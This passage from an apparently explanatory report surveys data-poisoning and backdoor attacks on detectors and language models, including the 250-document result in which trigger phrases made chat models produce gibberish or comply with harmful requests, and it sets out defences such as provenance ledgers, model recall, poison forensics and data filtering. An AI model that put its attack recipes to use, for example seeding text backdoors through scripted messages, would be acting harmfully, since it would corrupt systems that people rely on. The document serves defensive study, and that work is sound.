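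With a quarter of the training photographs poisoned, six of the seven objects each caused one common type of network to give the chosen name to at least 98% of new photographs showing that object. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 98% or higher. Without a trigger, the chosen name came up about 10% of the time, as chance would predict with ten people, so the objects caused the errors. Earrings, which sit at the edge of the face, reached only 69%. Face recognition relies mostly on the middle of the face, and sunglasses also worked less well when the researchers moved them away from it.

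The same study tested four defences that had worked on digital triggers, and all four did badly. One found only about 40% of the poisoned photographs, and when the researchers removed those and retrained the model, the attack's success fell by less than 2%. The defences rely on a trigger affecting the inside of a network differently from ordinary image content, but sunglasses are ordinary image content.

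Later work showed that an attacker may not need to take any pictures. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public photograph collections for objects, such as jeans, that often appear next to many other things. They could turn such an object into a trigger just by relabelling photographs that contained it. In a battlefield archive, an intruder who could change labels might do the same with fuel drums or camouflage nets. Every image would be genuine, so a check for edited images would find nothing.

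Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloaking*, filmed 19 videos totaling about 11,800 frames and found that natural objects worked as triggers for object detectors even as distance, angle and lighting changed. But the attack they studied assumes that the attacker supplies the victim's model, either as an outside contractor or as the source of a pretrained network.

The three studies show that everyday objects make good triggers. But in all of them the attacker could change labels or prepare the model, so they do not show that an enemy could plant a backdoor just by placing the right objects in front of a camera.

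### When every label is correct

An army might plant a backdoor solely by changing what the other side films. It could fix the same unusual panel to many of its trucks, which the other side's annotators would correctly label "truck" in the footage. The army would later put the panel on a missile launcher, hoping that a model retrained on that footage would classify the launcher as a truck.

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested something very similar on faces, as a baseline for a more elaborate attack. They added correctly labelled photographs of one volunteer in sunglasses to the training set, then checked whether the model mistook a second volunteer in sunglasses for the first. For four of the five pairs of volunteers, this never worked, even when the added photographs made up 10% of the first volunteer's pictures. For the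 fifth pair, it worked 81.5% of the time. But that pair was unusual, because the model confused the two people 26% of the time even without poisoning. Dao and colleagues think the first volunteer's own eyeglasses, visible in some clean pictures, resembled the sunglasses.

The four failures probably occurred because the model could already recognise the first volunteer by face, so training did little to make it rely on the sunglasses. Similarly, a truck with a panel still looks like a truck, so the model can recognise it without using the panel. The launchers with wooden wheels described earlier are different, because the wheels were the easiest way to tell a decoy from a real launcher. If this explanation is right, an enemy with only scene access has its best chance where two classes are hard to tell apart.

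The more elaborate attack hides faint traces of the trigger in correctly labelled pictures that do not show the trigger itself. An attacker has to edit the stored images, so access to the scene is not enough. At its stronger setting, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time for all five pairs. When Dao and colleagues tried the same method on animal pictures, with a tennis ball as the trigger, it succeeded at most about 36% of the time.

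A newer study, *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026), suggests that a specially shaped object might work without any editing. The attack targets detectors that use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The attacker places the object on some cars, which annotators correctly label "car". The trained detector then mistakes a pedestrian or cyclist with the same object for a car. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, this worked 73% of the time against one widely used detector, and the attacker did not need to know which detector the victim would use.

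This attack is much closer to what an army with access to the scene could do, and it is the most worrying result here for a force that trains on its own recordings. However, the researchers added the object's points to existing civilian driving data by computer, and they say it is an open question whether a real object would work. The object might also partly fool a clean detector, because its shape was optimised to make a detector report a car. Testing it on an unpoisoned detector would show how much of the effect is due to evasion rather than poisoning.

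### Triggers that go off by accident

A physical trigger can activate the backdoor when the attacker doesn't want it to. Dao and colleagues tested two triggers, a fake beard and sunglasses. With the beard, similar-looking items activated the backdoor 50.8% of the time, and other people wearing the beard activated it 12.5% of the time. With the sunglasses, the rates were 0.7% for similar-looking items and 13.9% for other people wearing them. A change to the attack cut the rate for other people to 3.9% with the beard and 2.5% with the sunglasses, but did little to reduce activations by similar-looking items.

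A military attacker therefore risks detection with either a common or an unusual trigger. One that looks like a common tarpaulin will not attract attention in the training images, but it may activate on dozens of ordinary vehicles and reveal that something is wrong. A highly unusual panel will rarely activate the trigger by accident, but annotators are more likely to ask what it is. Defenders can look for groups of odd mistakes that share an object, instead of treating each mistake as noise.

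### Infrared, aerial and radar detectors

Armies use infrared cameras to find vehicles and people at night. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor triggered by an ordinary-looking sign with an electric heater attached, which costs less than five dollars and works by remote control. People can see the sign but not recognise it as a trigger, because it depends on heat. The researchers trained detectors on civilian infrared pictures from roads, in which they had added simulated hot or cold patches to cars and either changed the cars' labels to "person" or deleted the labels.

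This attack needed far less poisoned data than TNO's. In the main tests, on a dataset of 13,460 images, the attack success rate rose quickly as the poisoning rate increased.

| Share of infrared images poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 52.8% |
| 2% | 85.3% |
| 5% | 92.5% |
| 10% | 97.3% |
| 20% | 97.9% |

Yin and colleagues then filmed real heated signs in a car park and at a road junction. The backdoor worked up to 98.4% of the time. They could also limit it to a range of temperatures. One detector missed 98.4% of triggered cars when the sign was at or below 26.6°C, but only 8.7% at or above 36.8°C. A second version affected every car within a chosen distance of the sign, so one sign could hide several vehicles.

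The outdoor tests were fairly favourable to the attacker. The researchers recorded the clean and triggered videos at the same sites with the same camera, and at the junction the trigger had a fixed position and viewing angle. They also changed the labels, so an enemy would need access to the archive or have to rely on annotators' mistakes. Annotators seem unlikely to make such mistakes, because a car with a hot sign on it still looks like a car.

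The temperature control also had the accidental-activation problem. At first, triggers outside the chosen range still worked more than half the time, so Yin and colleagues had to add pictures of those triggers with correct labels to teach the detector the difference. An enemy without access to the labels would get some help with this step from honest annotators, who would label those pictures correctly.

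There is less evidence on aerial images, even though drones and satellites collect many of them. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a review, describes early backdoor tests that relied on changing the labels of satellite images of land use. More recent work on vehicles seen from above has concentrated on evasion. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) studies printed patches that fool a finished detector and still calls overhead detection "relatively underexplored".

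Synthetic aperture radar builds pictures from radar echoes and works through cloud and at night, so armies use it heavily. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), attacks on models that recognise targets in these images exist only in simulation. *SAIPAS* itself simulates placing metal corner reflectors near a vehicle, which is again evasion rather than poisoning. Corner reflectors are cheap and soldiers already know how to use them, so an obvious next experiment would be to simulate a backdoor with reflectors as the trigger.

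*Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) does poison radar data, but on a much smaller scale, by changing the labels of human movements recorded by short-range radar. The attack's effect depended strongly on how similar the swapped movements were. The system is civilian, and the attacker again has access to the labels.

### The 250-document result

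Attackers seem to need much less poisoned data to corrupt a language model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), which reported the largest experiments on the subject up to then. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until it saw the phrase and then produce nonsense.

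The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on all four sizes of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers also trained existing models further, which is closer to military retraining. They used poisoned examples to make two chat models comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The models still refused harmful requests when a phrase was only similar to the trigger, so these text triggers were much more precise than a fake beard.

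Some results favour the defender. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They also tested only simple behaviours, on models much smaller than some now in use.

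### Why the vehicle detector needed so much more

TNO's attack used about as many poisoned examples as the attack on the largest language model, although they made up a share of the training data about 125,000 times larger (20% compared with 0.00016%). TNO had only 1,456 images in total, including those it set aside for testing, so 20% is at most 291 images. The next table gives estimates of the number of poisoned examples in each of the main experiments, based on the sizes of their datasets.

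| Study | Share poisoned | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoDetect*, YOLOv10 | 20% | At most 291 images | 10% success at best |
| *AutoDetect*, YOLOv3 | 40% | At most 582 images | 52.2% success at best |
| Wenger and colleagues, faces | 25% | About 143 photographs | At least 98% for six of seven objects, on one network |
| Yin and colleagues, infrared | 2% | At most 269 images | 85.3% success |
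| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 0.00016% | 250 documents | Gibberish whenever the trigger appeared |

Three very different attacks succeeded with 140 to 270 poisoned examples, while TNO's failed with a similar number. So TNO's result doesn't show that detectors need a high poisoning rate. Something else about the experiment must have made the backdoor hard to plant, but the studies differ in so many ways that any explanation is only an informed guess.

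The task explains part of the difference. The gibberish backdoor succeeded if the model produced any nonsense, and nothing in the text after the trigger pointed to a better answer. A backdoored vehicle detector has to give one particular wrong answer while the tank is still in plain view. However, backdoors have worked in face recognition and infrared detection, which present the same difficulty.

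The position of the trigger probably matters more. A trigger phrase comes directly before the text it affects. The sunglasses were on the face, and the simulated hot patches were on the cars. TNO's square was in the corner of the image, often far from any vehicle, and had to change the class of every object in it. Position can't be the whole explanation, because BadDet originally put its trigger in the corner too and worked better on civilian photographs.

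The false labels may also have interfered with training. Each of TNO's poisoned images could contain a normal tank labelled "truck". With so few clean images to counter these labels, a detector could easily learn that tanks are often trucks and ignore the square. The poisoned documents did not mislead the language models about ordinary text, because clean documents did not contain the trigger. The infrared detectors were also trained on false labels, and at 20% poisoning they lost only a few points of accuracy on clean images. But their dataset was nine times larger, and the hot patch on the car consistently marked which labels would be false.

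An experiment could settle much of this by putting the square on the vehicles, keeping the number of poisoned images at 250 and increasing the number of clean images from 1,000 to 100,000. If the attack's success rate stayed the same, the rule from language models would apply to vehicle detectors as well. TNO did not have enough images to try this, but a defence ministry with millions of labelled frames does.

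Until someone runs that experiment, developers should not rely on a large archive to protect a detector from backdoors. In the earlier example, 2,000 staged frames made up just 0.04% of an archive of 5 million. That share sounds negligible, but 2,000 is eight times the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed. (The staged frames would mostly have correct labels, which makes a backdoor much harder to plant, as the face experiments showed.)

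### Models that read field reports

The 250-document result applies most directly to language models that armed forces train on text from the field, such as patrol reports, intercepted messages, captured documents and local social media. The enemy writes some of that text. An enemy that broadcast ten scripted radio messages a day to be intercepted would reach 250 in 25 days, if the force intercepting them transcribed and kept them all.

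Text also suits the attacker better than images do. A panel looks different in photographs depending on distance, dirt and light, but a code word is the same in every transcript, apart from transcription errors. The attacker can choose a word that nobody else uses, so the backdoor will not be triggered by accident, and can later trigger it by saying the word on the radio. If the backdoor made the model produce gibberish, a tool that summarises intercepts would fail when the attacker wanted, but its users would notice. A backdoor that quietly left one unit out of the summary would be more useful to the attacker, but Souly and colleagues did not test anything that subtle.

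The risk from intercepted messages depends heavily on how the developers use them. If they train a model to predict the messages themselves, the enemy controls both the trigger and the text that follows it, as in the gibberish experiment. If they train it to summarize the messages, the enemy controls only the input, and the developers' own analysts write the summaries that the model learns to produce. An analyst would either write a sensible summary of a nonsense message or discard it. This is the text version of clean-label poisoning, and the enemy would find it much harder to exploit.

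Developers can therefore reduce the risk with little effort by using enemy text only as input and training models only on target outputs that their own staff wrote. This doesn't protect the next model if the current model writes the target summaries and nobody checks them, because those pseudo-labels could pass on a backdoor.

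## Tracking where field data came from

If an army finds a backdoor in a fielded model, or learns that an enemy has controlled one of its drones, it has to find the bad data and every model trained on it. It can do this with provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and what people or software did to it afterwards, and lineage records, which link each piece of data to the models trained on it.

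### The NSA-led guidance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on these records with the FBI, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is non-binding guidance for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, among others.

The agencies recommend a provenance database that is a signed, append-only ledger, in which people can add entries but cannot change old ones. Whoever creates a file adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone who later changes the file signs the new version. The signatures should follow quantum-resistant standards, because a future quantum computer could forge many of the signatures in use today, allowing an enemy to insert backdated frames into an old archive.

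The document also recommends cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. If developers permanently crop, resize or flip a frame, they should store the result as a new entry and document the change. Storage devices should meet a federal encryption standard. Before each training run, developers should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database. For a force that retrains often, this may be the most useful rule in the document, because it catches tampering before a new model is trained.

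The agencies' advice on telling drift from poisoning is weaker. They say gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack. In a war, operators who follow this advice could mistake drift for an attack or miss a real one. Snow or a new camouflage pattern can change the data overnight, and the "boiling frog" attacker on the Abilene network needed only 5% more junk traffic each week.

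When there are few poisoned examples, the agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber them. This may help against some attacks, but the 250-document result is a reason to doubt that it works against backdoors.

### Later guidance and US law

The closest thing to an update is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), supply chain guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued in March with NSA and agencies from six other countries. It refers readers back to the 2025 advice and warns that hashes and signatures only show that data match what the source published, so they can't detect changes made before publication. The guidance describes lineage tracking as still "being developed". It also recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components, and an incident response plan.

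NCSC-NZ also states that the earlier joint reporting "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The 2025 document explains how such attacks work and estimates what some of them cost, but it describes no actual incident, so the claim is not evidence of a military case.

US law is more binding but less specific. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. It lists model tampering and supply chain attacks among the threats but does not name data poisoning. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) does, and it orders a security framework for contractors to follow, which must cover the data used to develop a system. Neither section mentions provenance or the 2025 guidance, so whether contractors must sign and log their data depends on how the Pentagon writes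 the rules.

### From a camera to a model

In a signing system for drone footage, each camera would hold a secret key in a chip designed to make the key hard to extract. For each frame, the camera would calculate a hash, add its identity, the time, the position and a running number, and sign the whole record. Anyone with the matching public key could later check that the record was signed with the secret key and that nobody has changed the frame since.

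The archive then adds an entry each time somebody does something to the frame. An invented example shows what the entries might contain.

| Entry | Signed by | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera on drone 17 | Hash of the frame, time, position, running number |
| 2 | Cropping software | Hash of the cropped frame, and which frame it came from |
| 3 | Annotator 42 | The label "launcher" |
| 4 | Annotator 8 | A correction to "decoy" |
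| 5 | Training server | Use of the cropped frame and the corrected label in model 11 |

Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. If an intruder deletes the correction in entry 4, the hash stored in entry 5 no longer matches the entry before it. To hide the deletion, the intruder would have to rewrite entry 5 and everything after it. Someone who controlled the whole log and the signing keys could do that, so the force should regularly send the latest hash to another organisation. The rewritten log would then not match the hash that organisation holds.

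If an annotator turns out to work for the enemy, signed labels let the force remove every label that person wrote. When a model supplies the label, the entry should record the exact model version.

The training server records a model's lineage by saving a list of every frame and label it used, the training program, the starting model, and a hash of the finished parameters. The starting model matters because further training can leave its faults in place.

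Signatures also use bandwidth on a radio link. Under ML-DSA-87, a quantum-resistant standard that NSA has chosen for national security systems, each signature is 4,627 bytes. Signing 30 frames a second would add about 1.1 megabits per second, which is a lot for a small drone. The camera could instead sign one list of 30 frame hashes every second. At 32 bytes per hash, the list and its signature total about 5,600 bytes, or 0.045 megabits, and the archive can still check any single frame against the list.

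A force can use existing tools for some of this. The 2025 guidance recommends Content Credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a media file that record its origin and edits. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and some commercial cameras already add them when taking a picture. The format would suit photographs and video from drones. Radar returns and network logs would probably need a different format, although the signing would work the same way.

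### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows which device recorded a frame, as long as the device's key is safe, but not whether the scene was staged. If a drone films a plywood decoy of a launcher, the image will still carry a valid signature, and every later entry in the log can be accurate too. NSA and its partners acknowledge a version of this limit, noting that Content Credentials alone do not establish whether content is "true".

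Signing is therefore most useful against an enemy who breaks into a data store or tampers with a link.

The records help against staged scenes only after someone recognises a decoy. If troops capture a position and find that the launcher there is wooden, analysts can search the archive for every frame drones took within a few hundred metres during the previous month and correct the labels. Without recorded times and locations, they would have to search millions of frames by eye for the same launcher.

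### Signing in the field

A drone can sign its footage on board without a working link and upload it hours later. Sequence numbers then show which frames are missing. But jamming and crashes often cause gaps, so a gap is weak evidence of tampering. An enemy who can block only some frames could shape the data without forging anything.

Captured drones are a bigger problem. A good chip may keep the enemy from reading the key, but the enemy could still get valid signatures for false video by feeding it into the chip or pointing the camera at a screen. The force can revoke the key when it learns of the loss, but genuine frames from before the capture may still be waiting for upload. The captor could also set the drone's clock back to make new frames look old, so the archive should record when each frame arrived.

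An enemy can make a drone record the wrong position and time without capturing it, by broadcasting false satellite navigation signals. The camera then signs the wrong coordinates along with a real picture. Comparing the coordinates with landmarks in the frame or with the ground station's own records would catch large errors.

Many cheap drones send analogue video and have nowhere to put a signing chip. The ground station can sign the video it receives from them instead. That protects the footage from then on, but the station would also sign video from a hijacked link.

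Tracing is also harder in a coalition, because when Ukraine anonymises a frame for its partners, the original signature no longer matches it. Ukraine could sign the anonymised version separately and give it a reference number for the original. A British company that found a suspicious frame could then send the number to Kyiv, where somebody with access to the original could trace it. This only works if Ukraine answers quickly and tells its partners when it revokes a key.

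### Recalling the models trained on one unit's frames

Suppose that in late June a technician finds malware on the ground station of a drone unit. The malware could replace video before the station signed it. The unit was formed on March 1 and has supplied 12,000 of the 5 million frames in the archive. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The force revokes the station's key and takes the unit's frames out of the training set. Judging by the station's logs, the break-in happened on April 1, and 9,000 of the frames arrived after that date. The other 3,000 may be fine, but the intruder could have edited those logs. Removing all 12,000 shrinks the archive by only 0.24%, so it is safer to remove them all unless the unit filmed something no other unit has.

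The developers next search the lineage records for affected models.

| Model | How developers trained it | Link to the unit | What the force does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 10 | From scratch in February | None, because the unit did not exist | Restores it for now |
| Model 11 | Further training of model 10 in May | Trained on the unit's frames | Withdraws it |
| Model 12 | Further training of model 11 in June, on other units' frames | Started from model 11 | Withdraws it |
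| An ally's model | From scratch in June, on other units' frames | Model 11 supplied the labels | Asks the ally to withdraw it until people have checked the labels |

A search for models trained on the unit's frames would find only model 11. The force can find the other two affected models because the records also show which model each one started from and which model labeled its training data. Without this lineage, the force would have to guess which models were affected or withdraw every model released since March.

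Restoring model 10 takes little time on drones within reach, but drones out of contact will keep using the newer models until they return. The force therefore also needs a list of which version each drone carries. Because model 10 was trained only on winter footage, commanders could require an operator to confirm every target until a replacement is ready, or turn off automatic recognition where mistakes would do the most harm.

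The developers then train a replacement, starting from model 10 and using the other units' frames from March onwards. They discard the labels that model 11 wrote and have people relabel those frames, or at least the ones showing the kinds of vehicle an enemy would most want to hide. The ally has to do the same.

An ally or contractor can act only if somebody tells it about a problem. A House Armed Services Committee draft of next year's US defence bill includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could help.

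### Tracing poison from a single mistake

In the recall example, the force knew which unit to blame. But often the first sign of trouble will be a strange mistake, such as a model that calls a launcher a truck. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that traces one mistake back to the training data that caused it. The tests used civilian photographs, pictures of faces and files containing malware.

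The tool groups training examples by how they affect the model's parameters. It then makes a copy of the model approximately forget one group and tests the copy on the input that caused the mistake. If the copy still gives the wrong answer with as much confidence as before, the tool rules out that group as the cause. It repeats this with the remaining examples until it cannot rule out any more.

In one test, a score measured how far the model was from giving the attacker's answer. The score started at 0.09, fell to 0.02 when the tool removed a clean group of data, and rose to 6.91 when it removed a poisoned group, so the two were easy to tell apart.

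Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the tool found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another test used face photographs that Wenger and colleagues had collected, with ordinary eyeglasses as the backdoor trigger. The tool found 97.1% of the poisoned photographs, and 99.5% of the photographs it flagged were poisoned. An older detection method, which Shan and colleagues adapted for comparison, found 67.4% of the poisoned photographs, and most of the photographs it flagged were clean.

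The poisoned photographs it missed in the eyeglasses test contributed little to the attack. Leaving them out reduced the attack's success by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of poisoned photographs were left out at random.

Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own tool by making poisoned examples look more like clean ones to it. This mostly ruined the attack. In a test on faces, its success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, and the tool still found 96.7% of the poison. They did not run these tests on the eyeglasses, because an attacker can't easily redesign a physical object this way.

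The tool can also help distinguish poisoning from evasion. Shan and colleagues tested it on mistakes caused by four evasion methods, as well as ordinary errors, and it never identified poisoning as the cause. That would be valuable after a failure in the field, since recalling a model would not help if the enemy had only fooled it with a camouflage net.

To use the tool, a force needs the model, all its training data and the exact input that caused the mistake. That input may be lost if a drone crashes, and if a model overlooks a launcher, perhaps nobody will ever notice the mistake. On Avengers Labs, the ministry and the companies would have to run the tool together. Computing time also grows with the amount of data, and the slowest test took more than three hours on one machine, or about 50 minutes on five.

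Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might also use a "false flag" attack to make the tool's results implicate an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the results before anyone acts on them. They also note that the tool only identifies examples. To find out who supplied them, investigators need provenance records that an attacker could not have altered. In a coalition, a false accusation could do more damage than the poison if it made one ally stop sharing data with another.

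*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with the question of which drone was responsible. In federated learning, many devices each train on their own data and send changes to a shared model. Jia and colleagues' method, FLForensics, starts from a misclassified input and identifies the devices that poisoned the model. They report that it worked on five benchmark datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it. A force that collects raw footage in one archive would need a different method, though signed frames would already give it much of the answer.

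*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) applies the idea to code-completion models. Its tracing system starts from a bad completion that a user has reported, and does not need detailed records of how each training example changed the model. Armed forces would also want to avoid keeping those records, which would be enormous for a model that they retrain every few weeks.

### Removing poison without retraining

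Once developers know which examples are bad, they could retrain the model without them. Machine unlearning is meant to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen those examples, usually with much less computing than a full retraining. It doesn't work reliably yet, but a reliable version would be useful to a force that has just withdrawn its best model.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. According to *Position* (2026), the data to be forgotten consisted entirely of poison, so the methods failed even with no clean examples mixed in.

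*MUBox* (2025) found more mixed results on civilian images, again assuming that the developers had already identified the poison. Each method's success depended heavily on the type of attack and the setting. For example, one method preserved the model's ordinary accuracy with 2,500 falsely labelled images but not with 5,000.

Even full retraining can fail if developers have found only part of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of a training set. Removing 80% of the poisoned images and retraining from scratch did not eliminate the harmful effect. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, so 100 poisoned ones would have remained. The results were similar when the researchers poisoned only 0.2% of the data.

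This supports removing all 12,000 frames in the recall example instead of only those that look suspicious. Shan's tool found far more than 80% of the poison in its own tests, so it might find enough where there is no such simple rule. Nobody has shown that it would do as well on military footage.

One method Goel and colleagues tested, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did much better with partial information. It weakens the parameters that the known bad examples influenced most. It removed a simple backdoor when developers had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, although the model's overall accuracy dropped significantly.

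The same method failed completely when the poisoned data had labels swapped between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Annotators who confuse launchers with decoys would make much the same error. A force with that problem is better off restarting from a model that predates the bad labels, so it should keep every released version.

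## Checking new data before it is used for training

Recalling a poisoned model takes time and may not undo all the damage, so a military force has good reason to check new data before training on it. The most direct check is to train a model with and without a new example and compare the results. An early version of this check protected a spam filter.

### SpamBayes and reject on negative impact

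SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, considers an organisation that retrains the filter every week on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers. The organisation always labels the attacker's messages as spam, which is correct, so this is clean-label poisoning.

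The filter gives each word a score from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (spam). Before a small adjustment for rare words, the score of a word w is

score(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain w, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and that a supplier's name appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. The name's score is 0. If an attacker sends 101 messages containing the name, its score rises to 0.83. The same attack on a word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages would raise that word's score only from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack therefore has the most effect on words that are rare in the training set.

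Nelson and colleagues' simplest attack puts a whole dictionary into every attack message. Using 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old internet discussion system, the attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set. However, the poisoning rate greatly understates the influence of these messages because they were so long. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined.

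The defence, reject on negative impact, tests each candidate message before adding it to the training set. Nelson and colleagues drew 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the existing mail. They trained one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, then compared their mistakes on the 50 validation messages. They did this five times with different training and validation messages, and rejected the candidate if, on average, it made the results significantly worse.

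Nelson and colleagues tested the method on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 dictionary attack messages. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between those figures catches every attack message in the test without a false alarm. They call the experiment small and preliminary.

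Rejecting on negative impact failed against focused attacks, which aim to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targeted messages. The defence could not distinguish these attack messages from ordinary spam, because they affect only the classification of a future message and the 50 validation messages include nothing like it.

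A batch of drone footage that teaches a detector to miss one type of launcher would pass validation if the validation images did not show that launcher. A force can reduce this risk by including validation images of the equipment an enemy would most want to hide. That does not help against a backdoor, because the images would also have to show the trigger.

Computing time is another obstacle. SpamBayes retrains quickly because it mostly counts words, but testing 50,000 frames one at a time, with five trials each, would mean training a vehicle detector at least 250,000 times. A force would have to test whole batches instead, and a batch's effect is also easier to measure than a single frame's.

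### Attacks that get past outlier filters

A check that takes less work is to discard whatever looks unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters on civilian data. Two measured, in slightly different ways, how far an example was from its class average. The other three measured how badly a model fitted the example, how far the example departed from the main patterns of variation in the data, and its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

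Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. The attacker added poison equal to only 3% of the clean data, so a perfect filter could have removed all of it. But whichever of the five filters the defender used, errors rose from 3% to 24% on a collection of emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The attacker had chosen poisoned examples that stayed within the filters' limits and placed them close together, so that each had near neighbours.

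Video produces clusters of similar images even when the enemy doesn't try to create them. A drone that films a staged launcher for one minute at 30 frames a second records 1,800 nearly identical frames, so each has many near neighbours, while a brief glimpse of a real new launcher has few. A nearest-neighbour filter could therefore keep the staged scene and discard the valuable one, unless the developers first reduce each scene to a few frames.

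The tests by Koh and colleagues favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and the models were simple linear classifiers. Even so, the attack they tried hardly increased errors on one collection of handwritten digits. The filter based on how well a model fits each example significantly reduced the damage when the defender trained the model differently from how the attacker expected. A force should therefore keep its filters and training settings secret, but not rely on secrecy alone. People might also have noticed the poisoned examples, because the attacker designed them only to pass automatic filters.

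*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack on language models that survived all 11 data-level defences it tested. The paper recommends adding provenance records and audits of the trained model.

### SAGE

Outlier filters use no prior information about what poisoned data looks like. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, proposed starting with a handful of examples that an expert has labeled clean or poisoned. The US Army and Navy research offices partly funded the work, but the tests used civilian photographs.

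SAGE first trains a network on a separate photograph collection, so that it converts similar images into similar lists of numbers. It then compares each new image with the verified examples and calculates a score:

score = (sum of e^(τ × similarity) over the verified poisons) / (sum of e^(τ × similarity) over all verified examples)

The constant τ controls how much more the closest examples count. SAGE removes an image that scores 0.5 or more. Suppose τ is 13 and there are two verified poisons and 20 verified clean images. If a new image has a similarity of 0.9 to each poison and 0.6 to each clean image, it scores 0.83 and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to each clean image is 0.75 instead, it scores 0.41 and SAGE keeps it.

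The main tests used 20 verified examples, two clean images from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. In attacks meant to make a model misclassify one chosen image, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. SAGE removed no more than 2% of the training set, though between a third and a half of what it removed was clean. EPIC, an older method, discarded about 40% of the training set in some of the same tests. Models trained on SAGE's cleaned data lost up to about five percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

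SAGE performed less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this was still enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four clean-label backdoors, it reduced the attack success rate from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

The method requires the defender to have found some poison already. Armed forces may be better placed than most to do this, because troops who capture a wooden decoy launcher can mark every frame that shows it. The other poisons also have to resemble the verified ones. Decoys from one workshop probably would, but an enemy could vary the design. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use more diverse poisons, but they did not test this. They also warn that SAGE may work less well on images unlike ordinary photographs, such as medical scans, so it would need separate tests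 on infrared and radar images.

The clean examples must also be free of poison. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one is poisoned, but they cite a study of five other defences that rely on a clean set. All five performed badly when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, and a single poisoned image among 100 made one of them worse than a random baseline. In the same study, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that altered images without changing their labels, so verifying even 22 examples takes more than a quick look.

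### False alarms and unusual data

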